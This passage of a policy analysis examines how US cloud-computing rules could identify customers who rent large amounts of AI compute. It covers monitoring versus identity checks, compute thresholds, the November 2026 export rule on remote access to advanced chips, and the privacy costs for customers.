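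Whether monitoring is less intrusive than identity checks depends on the customer. An ordinary business would give up less, since the provider would not need its owners' names or a file of verified documents. But monitoring continues for as long as the account is open and can reveal when a customer works, how much computing it uses and which machines it contacts. The difference may be small for people who need anonymity. According to Kelly and Saade, a provider that notices warning signs may ask a new customer to switch off a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the customer's location, or to show an identity document to a camera. A dissident who connects through a VPN and gives no real address shows much the same warning signs as a fraudster.

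Providers may also cut off customers by mistake. NSTAC says that providers often have to act on probabilities well short of certainty, and that wrongly cutting off a customer can cause serious harm. Identity checks can exclude innocent people too, but those people at least know what they failed to provide, whereas a customer locked out by a risk score may never learn why.

How much monitoring exposes customers also depends on who receives the results. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies standing members of the consortium, partly because the public might mistake it for a surveillance program and courts might treat the providers as agents of the government. They would instead let providers pass on credible reports of abuse under agreed legal limits. With those limits and short retention periods, monitoring would expose most customers less than the identity files in the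 2024 proposal would, but it could easily expose them more if providers routinely gave agencies risk scores or activity logs.

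## Can checks be limited to customers who rent enough computing power to train large AI models?

The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have applied to every foreigner who rented even a small American server. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which few customers can afford, so a rule aimed at those customers could exempt almost everyone else. It would do little to stop the hackers who prompted the 2021 order, because they need only ordinary servers. It would instead help the government control who trains advanced AI, a concern that in Washington has mostly been about China.

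### Renting chips that China cannot import

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions covered the chips and not their use over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The bureau repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The bureau has since made claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, and another law firm, Morrison Foerster, considers those claims contestable.

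Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms now dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota, which would hardly be necessary if Chinese customers were a small part of the business. In the same week, Reuters cited three unnamed people as saying that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*).

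Chips can also be smuggled into China, where checks on cloud customers elsewhere would not affect them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips.

### Checking only the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks that would apply only above a threshold of compute. The government would set the threshold as a total number of computing operations and revise it regularly. Providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and can estimate operations from chip-hours without looking at the customer's work.

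Above the threshold, a provider would identify the customer and its owners, look for signs of fraud, and keep records. It would report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles set by the government. Egan and Heim also suggested barring providers from supplying this much compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

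They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would take business away from American companies and push China to build its own capacity. They also argued that renting gives the United States more control than selling, because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The argument is sound for future use, but cutting off an account doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained and copied.

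Microsoft supported a version of this idea in 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, called for KYC-style checks to make AI development more accountable. Its "KY3C" proposal would have required developers of powerful models to know the cloud they used, their customers and their content. Microsoft later supported Kelly and Saade, who rejected identity checks at enrolment. The two positions are compatible because checking a few very large customers costs far less than checking everyone. Amazon and Google belong to CCIA, which objected to the records that the 2024 proposal would have created on Americans.

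### How much compute is 10^26 operations?

President Biden's 2023 order on AI provisionally set a threshold of 10^26 operations, more than any model then known had needed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Training runs achieve less in practice, so suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

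- One chip-hour provides 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours.
- Over 120 days, or 2,880 hours, that requires about 24,000 chips.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. A researcher who rented one H100 for a year would reach about 1/8,000 of the threshold. A small web server, even at a generous 10^11 operations per second, would take about 32 million years to reach it. A threshold anywhere near this level would exempt the baker in Ohio, the exiled newspaper and nearly every other cloud customer.

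Providers would have to identify a customer when it reserved the chips, or when its use reached some fraction of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A provider that waited for the full total would identify the customer only when the training was finished. A high total also doesn't prove that a customer is training a large model, because companies use the same chips to run finished models. Running a popular chatbot could take 10^26 operations without any training.

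Providers can probably tell which customers are training large AI models. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that billing records and basic data on hardware use are likely to show this, along with how much compute a customer has used. This partly answers the industry's objection that providers cannot see what customers run. But providers cannot currently verify what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. Requiring providers to report large training runs is therefore more practical than requiring them to report models that could help hackers, as the 2024 proposal would.

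Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records, secure the models on their machines, verify facts about customers' work, and in some cases refuse or cut off compute for developers who break the rules. Their scheme would also cover American customers above the threshold, whom the 2024 proposal largely exempted. It would affect few companies, but it would make providers responsible for policing them.

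### What a threshold would miss

Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on specialised data may be more harmful than a large general one, and Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size needs about 24 chips for 120 days and costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Applying the lower threshold to all training would subject many more customers to checks, most of them harmless.

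A customer could also divide its work among providers. If it rented 6,000 chips from each of four companies for 120 days, each company would see about a quarter of 10^26 operations. Splitting a single training run this way is technically awkward, but companies that each applied the threshold alone would still miss it. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain what competition law would let providers share. Sharing this information would show competitors who was training large models and how much compute they bought, which many developers regard as a trade secret.

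Falling compute needs make it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given model each year. After three years, a model that once took 24,000 chips for 120 days would take 3,000 chips for the same time. The government could keep the threshold and miss such models, or lower it and identify more customers. Egan and Heim's plan for periodic revision allows either, but every reduction would weaken the threshold's privacy advantage.

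Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centers, so no outside provider checks them. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to companies that supply their own computing power. They acknowledge that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless other governments adopted similar rules.

Providers already hold figures on how much compute their customers use, so Egan and Heim write that controls based on compute use do not require sacrificing privacy. But the proposal would also require verified identities and reports to the government. Those reports would raise the same problem under the Stored Communications Act as the 2024 training report, although for far fewer customers.

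### The export rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has since imposed a compute threshold through its control over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for some exports, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country of advanced chips. A company needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

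"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, a measure from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

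This is far lower than a threshold of 10^26 operations, which 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform at the speed assumed above. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. It is lower partly because the bureau says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

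The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use, so a customer could rent a few hundred chips for years without reaching it. Morrison Foerster says that data centers networked to work as one are counted together. It is less clear whether capacity supplied to separate customers is also added up, because the bureau's explanation refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and elsewhere to supplying "companies". If it is, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would take a data center over the threshold.

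The headquarters test applies to both the customer and its ultimate parent, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. It does not cover a company that a Chinese citizen founded and runs in Singapore, unless that company has a parent in a listed country. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the bureau does not consider them a comparable security threat.

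"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal, so a chip seller cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask who will use the data center. The bureau expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after buying its chips, its owner or operator may need a license then.

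Data centers that were already supplying such companies have from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a business that regularly needs new chips.

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries.

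The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, but the rule does so only in part. The license requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it appears not to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

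### Chip sales to China and the Remote Access Security Act

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, dealt with chips sold to China itself. The government will now consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers there case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Applicants must supply supporting data and certify that the sale meets several conditions, including that the buyer carries out KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. A Chinese data center that buys H200s may therefore have to check its customers' identities, while no general federal rule requires an American cloud company to do so.

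The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap left by the bureau's 2009 opinion. It would amend the main export-control statute so that the government could regulate remote access to controlled technology without establishing that the chips had been exported. That could include access to chips in American data centers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. Its effect on privacy would depend mostly on the regulations that followed, because a power to control remote access does not determine which customers providers must identify.

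### What a headquarters check reveals

These measures require different information from customers:

| | Who is checked | Information needed | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Customers above a threshold of total operations | Identity, ownership and compute use | Reports on high-risk customers |
| November 2026 export rule | Customers of data centers that use the controlled chips | Headquarters, ultimate parent, ownership and control, and capacity rented | License applications, case by case |
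| January 2026 condition on sales to China | Remote users of the Chinese buyer's chips | Enough to screen out unauthorised users | Certifications and supporting data from the license applicant |

Checking where customers are headquartered avoids most of the objections to identifying every customer. Individuals have no headquarters, and someone who rents an ordinary web server, such as a dissident with a small website, uses none of the controlled chips. If a data center has a total capacity below 12,000,000 TPP and no linked sites, its operator can tell that it is under the threshold without asking where customers are based. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule also does not require a log of every connection.

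Operators of larger data centers have to collect more information about their customers. If the threshold applies to all Chinese customers together, an operator with thousands of H100s must find out where even its small AI customers are based, or cap the capacity it rents to those it has not checked. For most companies, a public register and a signed statement might be enough. But a company's address is little evidence of who controls it. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. To detect a front company, an operator has to investigate that company's owners, source of funds and perhaps customers, which means collecting much of the beneficial-ownership information that the 2024 proposal would have required.

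Companies with innocent links to China may suffer most from that investigation. The rule applies to ownership and control by persons in the listed countries, not to ethnicity or citizenship. A cautious operator may still demand more documents from a start-up with Chinese founders, or turn it away, because the operator could lose its supply of chips if it makes a mistake.

License applications may also disclose customers' names and plans to the government. An American provider would still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act, but it could ask for the customer's consent. A company that rents 800 advanced chips usually negotiates a contract and can refuse a disclosure clause or choose another provider. Its consent would be more meaningful than that of someone who accepts standard terms to rent a small server.
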